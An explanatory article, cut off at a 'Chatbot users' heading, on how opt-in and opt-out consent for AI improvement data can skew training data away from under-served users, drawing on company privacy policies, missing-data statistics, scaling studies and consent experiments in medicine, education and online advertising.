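# How opt-in data collection can skew the next model toward already well-served users

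## What is opt-in data, and how does it reach the next model?

Opt-in data collection means that a company uses a person's data only if that person actively agrees, whereas under opt-out collection it uses the data unless the person objects. AI developers apply these rules to improvement data, which is the user data they use to train or test the next version of a model. It includes recordings of people talking to a speech recogniser, conversations with a chatbot, and users' corrections and ratings.

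Some users agree to share their data and others don't, so the people in the data can differ systematically from the people the model serves. Statisticians call this selection bias. For example, suppose a voice assistant has a million users. It makes few errors for 900,000 of them, the well-served users, and many for the other 100,000, the under-served users, whose accent it handles poorly. The difference between the two groups' error rates is a performance gap. If the consent rate, the share of a group's users whose data the developer may use, is 30% among the well-served and 15% among the under-served, the developer can use data from 270,000 well-served users and 15,000 under-served ones. Under-served users then make up 10% of all users but about 5% of the people in the data. These numbers are hypothetical, and real under-served users may share more than others do.

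### From the consent screen to the training run

When someone with that accent sets up a new iPhone, Apple asks whether to turn on a setting called Improve Siri & Dictation. An owner who skips Siri at setup gets the question on first using it. According to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*, a HomePod speaker takes its setting from the phone that set it up, so a whole household may talk to it under one person's choice. On an Apple Watch that someone sets up for a family member, the setting is off and nobody can turn it on, so a child or grandparent wearing one contributes nothing, even if they would have agreed to.

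If the new owner agrees, Apple may store the audio of each request, the automatic transcript, Siri's response and the phone's approximate location. It files these under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, according to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*. No human hears most of this material. Before Apple suspended its review programme in 2019, its staff and contractors checked less than 0.2% of Siri requests, according to Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019). Google's language experts listened to around 0.2% of audio snippets, according to Google's *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*. At a rate of 0.2%, someone who makes ten requests a day would have about seven reviewed each year.

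People then label the sampled clips. At Microsoft, which runs a similar programme, employees and contractors listen to each clip and type out what they hear. Neeta Saran, an attorney at the company, calls the result "our ground truth", and staff compare it with the machine's own transcript to find where the system went wrong. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* describes a reviewer noticing that Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. With only the automatic transcript, a developer would have little sign that the customer hadn't said "Boston". Under-served users have the most to gain from human labelling.

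Developers also filter the data they collect. Microsoft removes account identifiers and text that could be a phone number or email address, and Apple tries to delete recordings that Siri made after waking by accident. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes unlinking chatbot conversations from user IDs and using tools to remove or obscure sensitive details. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such filters discard more data from some groups than from others. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that there is "very little transparency" about what companies remove.

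The developer can use what remains for training, often by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large, general body of data and training it further on a smaller, chosen set. Each step slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its output moves closer to the examples in the set, here the human transcripts. The developer can also hold back some clips as a test, run the new model on them and count its errors. People who declined are missing from the test too, so a better score is evidence about the people who agreed.

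Typed conversations follow much the same route but get different labels. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its help pages describe how reviewers read a subset of chats with Gemini, Google's chatbot, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses human judgments of answers. A developer collects judgments of which answers are better, trains a separate model to predict those judgments as a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

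### The rules in late 2026

Opt-in is now the exception for chatbots. Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* reports that King's team compared 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six companies train on users' chats by default and that some offer no way to refuse. A year later, Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that training by default was still the norm among major chatbots.

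Four companies give the details on their own pages. OpenAI's page is *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic has a separate page for paying organisations, *How do you use personal data in model training?*, and Microsoft has a page on privacy controls for its Copilot chatbot.

| Company | Personal accounts | Business and API accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | Trains on conversations unless the user opts out | No training unless the organisation opts in |
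| Google (Gemini) | Trains on chats while the "Keep Activity" setting is on; uses audio and live video only if the user opts in | Work and school accounts may have different terms |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user's model-training setting allows it | No training unless the customer joins a partner programme or sends feedback |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Trains unless the user opts out, with separate switches for conversation activity and voice | Work and school accounts have separate terms |

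(An API account lets a company build its own software on top of a model.) Meta has a comparable rule in Europe. In April 2025 it announced that it would train on Europeans' public posts and their conversations with its Meta AI chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that users could object before the project began on May 27.

These defaults also partly determine whose data is collected. People who use a chatbot only through an employer's account mostly contribute nothing, regardless of how well it serves them. Users can also withhold individual conversations. OpenAI and Google offer temporary chats that they do not train on, and Anthropic offers incognito chats, so a user who shares everyday questions can hold back medical or legal ones.

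Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on Claude conversations only if users switched the setting on, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic then announced its present rule in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). To keep using Claude after October 8, people on the Free, Pro and Max plans had to accept new terms and choose whether to allow training on their data. Anthropic would keep the data of those who allowed it for five years, and everyone else's for 30 days. It argued that the data would improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning and make its detection of harmful content more accurate.

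Anthropic presented this as a choice, and formally it was, but the pop-up for existing users had a large black "Accept" button and a small training switch that Anthropic had already set to on. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, which gave an earlier deadline of September 28, criticised the design as manipulative and argued that preticked boxes are not valid consent under European data protection law. The switch matters more than the button for who ends up in the data, because a person who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch shared their conversations, just as they would have under an ordinary opt-out rule.

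### Why voice recordings are different

As the table shows, Google can train on the transcript of a Gemini Live chat while Keep Activity is on, but it leaves out the recording unless the user opts in. In Europe, Google's legal ground for using chats is "legitimate interests", which does not require the user's agreement, while for audio it relies on consent. By default, then, Google gets the text, including any misheard words, without the audio that would let a reviewer correct them.

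The caution about audio goes back to 2019. That April, Fortune (2019) described how Amazon employees listened to people's requests to Alexa, transcribed them and fed the transcripts back into the software. Nico Acosta, who worked on a rival tool for building voice apps, called it "normal to train this way". Many customers had not known about it. After similar reports about Siri and Google Assistant, Apple and Google suspended human review and apologised.

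On August 28, 2019, Apple announced that it would stop keeping audio by default, ask users to opt in before anyone listened, and let only its own employees listen. It would continue to use computer-generated transcripts. Google at first planned to ask existing users to reconfirm their audio setting. By August 2020 it had gone further, switching the setting off for everybody and restarting human review only for those who turned it back on (Holmes, 2020, *Google will once again have human workers listen to users' voice recordings*). The setting is still off by default, according to Google's *Manage audio recordings in your Web & App Activity*. Microsoft stopped storing voice clips on October 30, 2020, and introduced its own opt-in over the following months.

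The companies want these recordings to help their systems understand more kinds of speech, but under an opt-in rule, the range of accents they collect depends on who agrees to contribute. Microsoft said that contributed clips would help its systems work "across a diversity of people, speaking styles, accents, dialects and acoustic environments". Google asked users to opt in so that the Assistant could learn more languages and accents.

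Amazon, by contrast, still trains on Alexa interactions and has people review what it calls an extremely small sample, though customers can change how it uses their recordings. In 2019 its spokesperson told Fortune that the reviewed clips came from "a random set of customers". Sampling this way has a statistical advantage, because a random draw from all customers includes each accent in rough proportion to its use, whereas a random draw from volunteers reflects only the mix of people who volunteered. But Amazon's reviewers may hear people who never thought about whether to share their recordings.

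### Ratings are voluntary under every rule

Some self-selection remains in a chatbot's data even under an opt-out default, because users choose whether to press a rating button. A ChatGPT user who has opted out of training can still rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation. At Google, someone who sends feedback with Keep Activity off also sends the last 24 hours of their chats. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement, in which a thumbs up or thumbs down lets the company store the whole conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it.

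The developer of an opt-out product therefore holds conversations from almost everyone who did not object, but ratings only from people who chose to give them. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* defends training on consumer data by citing its "breadth and diversity", and gives the example of models learning from the combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Copilot users. This is a good argument for using the conversations, but whether it applies to the ratings depends on which users give them.

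### The hypothesis

The idea that opt-in collection skews the next model toward people it already serves well is a chain of three links.

1. **Poor service lowers sharing.** People whom the assistant keeps misunderstanding see less reason to help its maker, so their consent rate falls. They may also use the product less, which leaves fewer recordings under any consent rule. The link fails if frustration has the opposite effect and people share their failures in the hope that someone will fix them.

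2. **Less sharing lowers data.** A group with a low consent rate supplies fewer examples to the next training run. This need not follow either. When reviewers transcribe one clip in 500, the scarce resource is human labelling, and a developer that can identify the group can draw more heavily on its few volunteers. Developers also get data elsewhere: Anthropic lists licensed datasets and paid crowd workers among its sources.

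3. **Less data keeps service poor.** With few examples from the group, the next model goes on making errors for it, and the cycle starts again. The link breaks if the model can learn what it needs from other people's data. Google reports one such case, in which it improved speech recognition for languages with little data by training a single model on transcribed audio from languages with plenty.

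## When does missing data from people who decline make a model worse for them?

Missing data makes a model worse for people who decline when they differ from the people who share in a way that matters for the task, and the model can't learn that difference from anyone else. Someone whose speech closely resembles that of thousands of consenting users loses little by declining. A low consent rate in a group is therefore weak evidence of harm on its own, and researchers have found groups for which a model's error barely changes when all their examples are removed from the training data.

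### Why the data is missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data according to what makes it go missing.

Data is missing completely at random if the missing part is a random subset of the whole. Suppose a bug wipes the consent settings of a random one in twenty users, and the developer treats them all as having refused. The developer then has less data but the same mix of people.

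Data is, confusingly, called "missing at random" when the people who share differ from the people who decline, but facts the developer has on record for everyone fully account for the difference. Suppose older users decline more often. If the developer knows everyone's age, and the 70-year-olds who share sound like the 70-year-olds who decline, it can restore the right mix by counting each older volunteer more heavily.

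Data is missing not at random if its absence depends on the missing content itself, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, two users may be the same age, live in the same town and use the same phone, but one stammers, gets cut off by the assistant every day and turns sharing off. Nothing in the developer's records distinguishes the two.

If poor service lowers sharing, opt-in data will tend to be missing not at random, unless the developer has a good record of how well it serves each user. Goetze, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *FLOSS*, expect data from people who opt out to be missing in the same way, because users may withhold sensitive material or stop sharing when the model's predictions disappoint them. They infer this from plausible motives and did not survey anyone.

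A developer can show that data is not missing completely at random by finding something on record, such as age or region, that predicts who shares. But as *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* explains, a developer can't use observed data to tell "at random" from "not at random". It would need the recordings that people refused to give. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, give a medical example. A doctor is more likely to weigh a patient who looks overweight, so among patients with identical records, the ones with no weight on file tend to be lighter. A researcher who later reads the file can't see what the doctor saw. Similarly, a developer may have no record of a user's frustration with an assistant.

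### Two averages

Training adjusts a model to make its average loss low, where loss is a number for how wrong the model is on an example. With opt-in data, the developer can average only over the people who consented. Write L for a user's loss, and let R be 1 if the user shares and 0 if not. The developer wants to minimise E[L], the average loss over all users, but it actually minimises E[L | R = 1], the average loss given consent. For any given model, the difference between them is:

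E[L | R = 1] − E[L] = P(R = 0) × (E[L | R = 1] − E[L | R = 0])

In words, the discrepancy is the share of users who decline, multiplied by the gap in average loss between people who share and people who decline. The number of consenters is not in the formula, so a developer whose product grows tenfold, with the same consent rates in every group, has ten times the data and the same discrepancy. Goetze and colleagues prove a version of this for federated learning, in which users' devices help to train a model without sending in their raw data. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, adds that correcting the selection only partly can leave an error that grows with how much users differ from one another.

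The two averages can also lead to different models. Suppose a voice assistant waits for a fixed length of silence before it treats a request as finished. Half a second is best for 80% of users, and 1.5 seconds is best for the other 20%, who pause longer. If the loss is the squared distance from a user's ideal setting, the best single setting is 0.7 seconds. But if the users who pause longer make up only 1 in 13 of those who consent, training produces a setting of about 0.58 seconds, which interrupts them more often than 0.7 would. Ten times as many consenters in the same proportions would make the 0.58 estimate more precise without moving it toward 0.7.

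Survey researchers have seen this happen in real data. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination with a reliable benchmark. One survey, run through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, and one from the US Census Bureau had about 75,000. Both estimates were much too high, while a much smaller survey by the polling company Ipsos was very accurate, according to Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA*. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median sample of 25,000 was off by 37% on average and one with a median of 2,700 by 14%, even though the researchers had weighted the larger survey to make it more representative. The sizes of these errors don't carry over to AI, because a survey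 estimates a single number and a model has to learn many patterns.

### An example with two groups

In this illustration, a product has 1,000,000 users, 80% in group A and 20% in group B, and members of A consent three times as often as members of B. The table below compares the resulting data with an even draw, which is the same number of people picked at random from all users.

| | Group A | Group B |
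| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Consent rate | 30% | 10% |
| People in the opt-in data | 240,000 | 20,000 |
| People in an even draw of 260,000 | 208,000 | 52,000 |
| Error with opt-in data, compared with the even draw | about 4% lower | about 33% higher |

Group B's share of the data falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 13, because it has 20,000 people instead of 52,000. If we assume that a group's error is proportional to its sample size to the power −0.3, B's error is about 1.33 times as high as it would have been, since (20,000 / 52,000)^−0.3 is about 1.33. Group A's error falls only slightly because A already had plenty of data.

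If the two groups are equally hard to learn, B's error would be about 1.5 times A's even with the even draw, because B is smaller. With the opt-in data, it is about 2.1 times A's. Doubling both consent rates would cut both errors by 19% and leave that ratio unchanged. The average error over all million users is about 6% higher with the opt-in data than with the even draw. But if the developer averages over only the people in its data, its figure will be about 11% below the true average, because few of those people are from B.

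The exponent comes from a speech recognition experiment in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained recognisers on increasingly large parts of an 11,940-hour collection and found that error scaled as the amount of data to the power −0.299. Across the tasks they tried, including translation and image classification, exponents ranged from about −0.07 to −0.35. That range would put B's penalty in the example between 7% and 40%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats such power laws as local fits whose slopes change from one setting to another.

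The example also assumes that nobody in B benefits from A's data. Hestness and colleagues measured how error falls with the total amount of data, not with one group's share of it. If the model learns something about B from A's examples, the 33% is too high.

### Three sources of harm

The 33% comes entirely from a shortage of examples. Real collections can be more lopsided than the one in the table. In English recordings from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' speech, accents from the United States and England make up nearly 95% of the training data with accent labels, according to *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025).

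How much missing data hurts a group depends on how much data remains. *WorldSpeech* (2026) further trained Whisper, an existing speech recogniser, on increasing amounts of speech in eleven languages. Error kept falling as hours were added, fastest over the first 200 and with diminishing returns after 500. These figures are for whole languages, so an accent of a language the model already handles may need far less speech. Still, a group that drops from 2,000 hours to 1,000 probably loses much less accuracy than one that drops from 100 to 50.

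Harm can also arise because one model has to compromise between groups, as with the pause setting. More examples from B may not fix this, since B's users may want something that A's users don't, and a model with too little capacity can't provide both. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained speech models of a fixed size on 11,000 to 180,000 hours of speech, keeping the mix of languages roughly constant. As the data grew, performance improved for most languages but got worse for some. The researchers suspect interference from similar languages, such as Chinese interfering with Cantonese.

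Finally, the people who share may be unrepresentative of their own group. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical dataset that samples ages evenly overall but has too few pregnant people over 40. Something similar could happen inside group B. Suppose 150,000 of its members have a mild accent and 12% of them consent, while 50,000 have a strong accent and 4% consent. B still contributes 20,000 people, as in the table above, but 18,000 of them have a mild accent and only 2,000 have a strong one. Strong accents therefore make up a quarter of the group but a tenth of its data. If the developer notices that B is scarce and gives all of its volunteers more weight, most of the added weight will go to mild accents. I expect this to be the hardest of the three problems to notice, because the developer's group totals can look fine.

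### How much does a group's share matter?

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, gave the question a simple mathematical form. They modelled a group's loss as the sum of three terms:

loss for group g ≈ σ² × (examples from g)^−p + τ² × (all examples)^−q + δ

The first term shrinks only with more data from the group itself, the second shrinks with more data from anyone, and δ remains however much data is collected. The sizes of σ and τ determine how much each kind of data matters. The group's share of the data is irrelevant if σ is zero, and other people's data doesn't help if τ is zero, as the A and B example assumes.

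Rolf and colleagues then fitted the formula to five datasets, and the results varied widely. In a task with pictures of animals and vehicles, a group's results depended almost entirely on its own examples. In a task with book reviews, reviews from other genres helped a lot. The exponent p ranged from about 0.02, which would raise group B's own-data term by 2%, to 0.54, which would raise it by 68%. They warn against reading much into the exact fitted values, since quite different ones could fit the same data.

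The damage became obvious when a group's share of the training set was small. In the picture task, the average loss over the whole population rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% of the training set. With photographs of skin lesions, it rose sharply once patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20%. Their theory also gives developers a reason to care even if they only want a good average. If groups differ only in size, the mix that minimises the average loss over all users gives small groups more than their share of the population, because each extra example from a small group lowers that loss more. For group B, with p at 0.3, the best share would be about 26%, compared with the 8% it gets when only consenting users' data is collected.

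More recent work has found that leaving some groups out of the training data doesn't make a model worse for them. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) used coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments. They split each dataset into two groups in several ways. For each split, they built eleven training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and fine-tuned a model on each set. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

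The usual explanations did not consistently predict which groups would suffer. Groups that were scarce in the model's earlier training data did not reliably gain from a bigger share. The model's earlier performance on a group was related to the gain for X-rays and comments, but not for skin photographs. This complicates the hypothesis about opt-in data, which concerns people the current model serves badly, because those people may or may not be the ones who would gain most from extra data.

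The distance between the two groups' internal representations did predict the effect. An internal representation is the list of numbers that a neural network turns an input into and bases its answer on. Alloula and colleagues trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones. Colour doesn't help with that task, so red and green digits had similar representations, and the network could handle a colour that was missing from its fine-tuning data. The task does require identifying the digit, so low and high digits had separate representations, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply when that group was missing from the fine-tuning data.

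They also proved that changing the mix of groups can change either group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. Here ε measures how much the two groups' representations differ among inputs with the same correct answer. It is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that a representation falls in any given set. The proof covers a model whose representations stay fixed while its final layer is retrained. When they retrained whole networks, they found the same pattern with larger effects, and loss was up to ten times as sensitive to a group's share.

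I think this is the best recent evidence on the question, but every task in it was a yes-or-no classification, and the groups were coarse, such as white and non-white. Alloula and colleagues caution that a null result for such a split doesn't show that ethnicity is irrelevant. Transcribing speech is also a different kind of task, and an accent changes the sounds the model has to interpret, so accents may behave more like the digits than the colours.

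### When little harm follows

When groups share patterns, a model trained on one group's data can also improve for the others. *PAREDA* (2026) fine-tuned Whisper on research discussions among speakers with several accents. The smaller versions of the model generally did worse when tuned on one accent than on all of them. The smallest version got 12.6% of words wrong on Indian-accented speech after tuning on that accent alone, and 11.9% after tuning on everyone. A speaker with an Indian accent who declined to contribute would still have benefited from other people's recordings.

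Training data in one language can also improve a model in another. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with text models covering up to about 400 languages. Languages that shared a script or family tended to help each other most. Between unrelated languages the help was often lopsided, so data in one language may help another without the reverse being true.

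A flexible model with ample data for each group can also fit each one with less compromise. For example, it can learn to recognise a slow speaker and wait, instead of using one pause setting for everyone. Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages raised the loss on each one, but less so in larger models. They estimate that a developer could serve four times as many languages without worsening performance on any of them by using a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much total data, or 32% less data per language. In speech recognition, Chen and colleagues cut the average word error rate on their 50 languages with the least data from 59% to 45% by moving from a model with 1 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to one with 9 billion. The amount of data explained only about half of the variation in error between languages. Some, such as Spanish and Italian, are easier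 to transcribe because their spelling closely follows pronunciation.

But a larger model can't make up for data that is missing altogether. Chen and colleagues had only one hour of Japanese speech with English translations, and their larger models were hardly better at translating Japanese speech into English than their smaller ones.

A group needs fewer new examples when the base model is strong. Longpre and colleagues found that, for single-language models, starting from a multilingual model beat starting from scratch until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens (short pieces of text), depending on the language. Few groups of volunteers will supply nearly that much. Alloula and colleagues found that balancing the fine-tuning data for two large medical-imaging models by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by type of scan or camera position raised accuracy by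 about 3 percentage points.

But a performance gap can also come from the base model. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition models* (2026) trained small classifiers to identify speech sounds from the internal representations of existing speech models, using speakers from one demographic group at a time. In the later layers, where the classifiers worked better, they did best on the same groups regardless of whose speech they had been trained on. The study kept the speech models themselves fixed, and retraining them might have changed more. In a system built this way, whether users share their data would make little difference to how well it works for them.

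## Who agrees to share data, and who declines?

Who declines varies from study to study. In some health studies, better-educated and better-off people were more likely to let researchers reuse their medical records, and the sickest patients were less likely to. But when researchers offered to buy Facebook data, younger, poorer and less educated people asked for less money, so a company that bought data would get more of it from them. Most of this evidence comes from studies of medical files, student records and web browsing, which compare people by traits such as age and income, not by how well a product works for them.

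### Health records

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies in which patients or their representatives decided whether researchers could reuse health records. Thirteen studies used opt-in, one used opt-out and one used both. On average, 84% of people agreed in the opt-in studies, compared with 96.8% in the opt-out study.

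Developers shouldn't expect 84% of users to agree on a consent screen. The opt-in studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%, and three large ones supplied more than four-fifths of the people in that average. In those three, a clinician, a hospital registration clerk or a telephone interviewer asked for consent. When researchers asked by post, 56.5% agreed.

The one study that compared the two rules directly found a much wider difference. In 2012, Berry and colleagues reported a trial in South Australia that asked mothers for permission to link their babies' vaccination and hospital records. They randomly assigned 564 mothers to an opt-in letter and 565 to an opt-out letter. The consent rate was 21% under opt-in and 96% under opt-out. Few mothers in either group replied, so the result depended mainly on how the researchers counted those who didn't.

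With the opt-in letter, 79% of families were missing from the data, compared with 4% with the opt-out letter. By the formula in the previous section, the same difference between families who shared and those who declined would distort an average about 18 times as much under opt-in as under opt-out.

De Man and colleagues conclude that people who opt in are more likely to be male, educated, well-off and healthy, but the evidence is thin. Only six of the opt-in groups had a sound statistical comparison between people who agreed and people who declined, and each covered only some traits.

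| Trait | Opt-in groups with a difference | Opt-in groups with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 1 (women declined more) | 3 |
| Education | 2 (educated people agreed more) | 0 |
| Income | 1 (the highest earners agreed more) | 1 |
| Socioeconomic status | 1 (people in deprived areas declined more) | 1 |
| Age | 3 (older people agreed more in one and declined more in two) | 3 |
| Ethnicity | 2 (white youths agreed more in one, Pacific women declined more in the other) | 0 |
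| Health | 2 (sicker patients declined more) | 1 |

The finding on sex rests on one British study of patients with anaemia, and the finding on income rests on the Australian trial. Some differences were large, though. In the Australian trial, mothers with a university degree were about 3.4 times as likely to opt in as mothers who had left school by about 16, although the plausible range is 1.5 to 7.8.

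Among the mothers who got the opt-out letter, Berry and colleagues found no difference in education or income between those who objected and those who didn't. But only 25 objected, too few to learn much from, and the researchers did not test whether opt-in produced more bias than opt-out.

The differences in health may matter most for AI, because they involve people with hard cases. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry, 13% of the patients who hadn't given consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who had. The registry's records don't distinguish patients who refused from patients who were never asked, so some of this skew may come from clinicians who didn't ask because they were busy or wanted to be tactful. A developer that saw only the final dataset couldn't distinguish refusals from missed requests either.

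Eleven of the 15 studies used hospital data, and most involved patients with a particular diagnosis, who may care more than other people about research on their illness. Someone deciding whether to share voice recordings has no comparable reason to agree.

### Student records

Universities use learning analytics, software that learns from earlier students' records and can predict which students are falling behind. For *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) emailed 4,000 students at the University of Michigan to ask, hypothetically, whether they would let the university use their data this way. They contacted equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers from each ethnic group except Black students, of whom the university had too few.

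Only 272 students replied, and 72% of them agreed. The groups differed mainly in their response rates. I calculated the last two columns of this table from the published counts, treating students who didn't reply as declining under opt-in and agreeing under opt-out.

| Group | Emailed | Replied | Agreed | Consent rate under opt-in | Consent rate under opt-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
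| White | 1,108 | 98 | 71 | 6.4% | 97.6% |
| Asian | 1,104 | 72 | 57 | 5.2% | 98.6% |
| Hispanic | 1,104 | 74 | 52 | 4.7% | 98.0% |
| Black | 684 | 28 | 17 | 2.5% | 98.4% |
| Women | 2,000 | 166 | 116 | 5.8% | 97.5% |
| Men | 2,000 | 106 | 81 | 4.1% | 98.8% |

Under opt-in, White students would have been about 2.6 times as likely as Black students to be included in the data. Under opt-out, the two groups would have been almost equally likely to be included. Women would have been over-represented under opt-in and very slightly under-represented under opt-out, because they replied more often both to agree and to refuse. The same replies can therefore skew the data in either direction, depending on whether not replying counts as refusal or consent. More students might have replied if the choice had been real and binding.

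The headline of the university's own account of the study, *Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2021), goes further than the results. Women were more likely than men to reply, and among students who replied, Li and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement by gender or ethnicity. Of the 28 Black students who replied, 61% agreed, compared with 72% of the White students, but with so few Black students, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

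Li and colleagues may also have dismissed an effect of wording too quickly. Half the emails invited students to opt in and half invited them to opt out. Among students who replied, 78% agreed to share with the opt-in wording and 67% with the opt-out wording. The paper reports a p-value of 0.39, which would mean that a difference this large is common when wording has no effect, but a standard test on the published counts gives about 0.04. Confusion might explain some of the difference, since one student clicked "yes" thinking it meant sharing data when it meant opting out.

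One of the researchers argued in an Inside Higher Ed opinion piece that when a student declines to share data, support tools can be expected to become less accurate for similar students. This applies the hypothesis about opt-in data to education, but the email survey tested only who replies and who agrees to share.

### Selling Facebook data

The main evidence against the idea that disadvantaged people share less comes from an experiment with real money. For *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024) recruited 5,028 American Facebook users and asked what they would charge to share their data with the researchers and with advertisers. They asked separately about five kinds of data: profile pages, posts, likes, lists of friends and followers, and answers to the study's own survey.

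For each kind of data, participants saw a list of prices and said yes or no to selling at each one. They then typed the exact lowest price they would accept, or said they wouldn't sell at any price. A computer drew an offer at random between $0 and $95. Each participant had a 2% chance that the researchers would actually carry out one of their answers. If that happened, the sale went ahead if the offer was at least the price they had typed.

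Under this procedure, people do best by typing the lowest price they would accept, because what they type never changes the offer. Suppose someone would accept $40 for their data. If they type $60 and the computer draws $50, they miss a sale they wanted. If they type $20 and the computer draws $30, they have to sell for less than the data is worth to them.

Lin and Strulov-Shlain also randomly varied the screen in two ways. Some participants saw "no" already selected at every price (an opt-in default), some saw "yes" (an opt-out default), and the rest saw nothing selected. Separately, half the lists ran from $0 to $50 and half from $50 to $100. This range served as a price anchor, which influences people's idea of a reasonable price without restricting their answer.

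According to the version published in 2025, people asked for 22% less under the opt-out default than under opt-in, and 37% less with the low list than with the high one. But the low list also made people more likely to refuse to sell at any price. In the 2024 version, they refused in 21.2% of answers with the low list and 15.5% with the high one.

People who asked for less money for their data tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and they clicked on more Facebook advertisements. A company that offered everybody the same moderate price would therefore buy too much data from them and too little from older, richer and better-educated users. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern in the Australian vaccination trial. One possible reason is that mothers in the trial had to return a form to agree and got nothing for it, whereas the Facebook users gave up money by refusing. People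 with little spare time or money might therefore ignore the form but accept the payment.

### More data or less bias

The people who asked for less were also, on average, the most influenced by the screen's design. A company that uses a more persuasive screen to collect more data may therefore get a less balanced sample. Suppose there are 100 poorer and 100 richer users. With a neutral screen, 50 of the poorer users and 40 of the richer ones agree to sell their data. With a more persuasive screen, 80 and 50 agree. The company now has data from 130 people instead of 90, but the share who are poorer has risen from 56% to 62%. If an even more persuasive screen brought in 95 and 90, the mix would be almost balanced, because hardly anyone would be left out.

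Lin and Strulov-Shlain measured this trade-off by simulation. For every whole-dollar price from $25 to $90, they used participants' answers to work out who would have sold under each of the six combinations of default and price list. They measured bias by how much the sellers' average traits, such as income, age and education, differed from those of all participants. The opt-out default with the low price list always gathered the most data, but another design was often less biased.

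When a company switched from the design that collected the most data to the one with the least bias at the same price, it typically cut bias by about 4.8% for every 1% of data it gave up. The two designs differed most when few people sold their data. At high prices they were often the same, since most people sold regardless of how the screen looked.

The experiment is good evidence that a persuasive price can worsen the mix of people who share data, but much weaker evidence that an opt-out default does. The price list had a clearly larger effect on people who put a low value on their data, with a correlation of −0.46. For the default, the correlation was only −0.04.

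Lin and Strulov-Shlain present the experiment as a proof of concept and warn that the prices and the pattern of who asks for less may change in other settings. A consent screen for voice recordings usually offers no payment, and its developer wants the data for a different purpose than an advertiser does. Poorer users are also not necessarily under-served. Buying data could help if a speech recogniser works poorly for a dialect common among poorer people, but it could make the skew worse if the recogniser works poorly mainly for elderly speakers.

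### Cookie banners

Cookies are small files that let a website recognise and track a browser, and many sites ask visitors to accept or reject them. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran a field experiment on these choices. In the paper's January 2026 version, the participants were 563 American adults who had installed a browser extension that showed its own cookie banners and, where it could, passed their choices on to the websites. They first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week, while the extension varied the banner at random.

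When the banner showed every option plainly, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% of the time in their own browsing. Hiding the "reject all" button behind an extra click cut rejections by 18 percentage points on the assigned sites and by 9 points in ordinary browsing. Hiding "accept all" instead cut acceptance by more than 40 points in both settings. The order and colour of the buttons changed choices by about 4 points at most. If the same holds for chatbots, the prominence of the "Accept" button in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up probably had little effect on its own.

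During ordinary browsing, people closed the plain banner without choosing 22% of the time. Most American websites treat closing it as acceptance, but 52% of participants thought it meant rejection. Some people in a dataset may therefore believe they declined, and a skew can reflect who misunderstood the banner as well as who objected.

About 69% of participants also made different cookie choices on different sites. They were less willing to accept cookies on adult, political and government sites, and more willing on popular or familiar ones. So a developer can't safely assume that someone who shares data with one product will share it with another. All these figures come from people who had agreed to let researchers track their browsing, so the study probably included few people who strongly object to tracking.

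### Chatbot users

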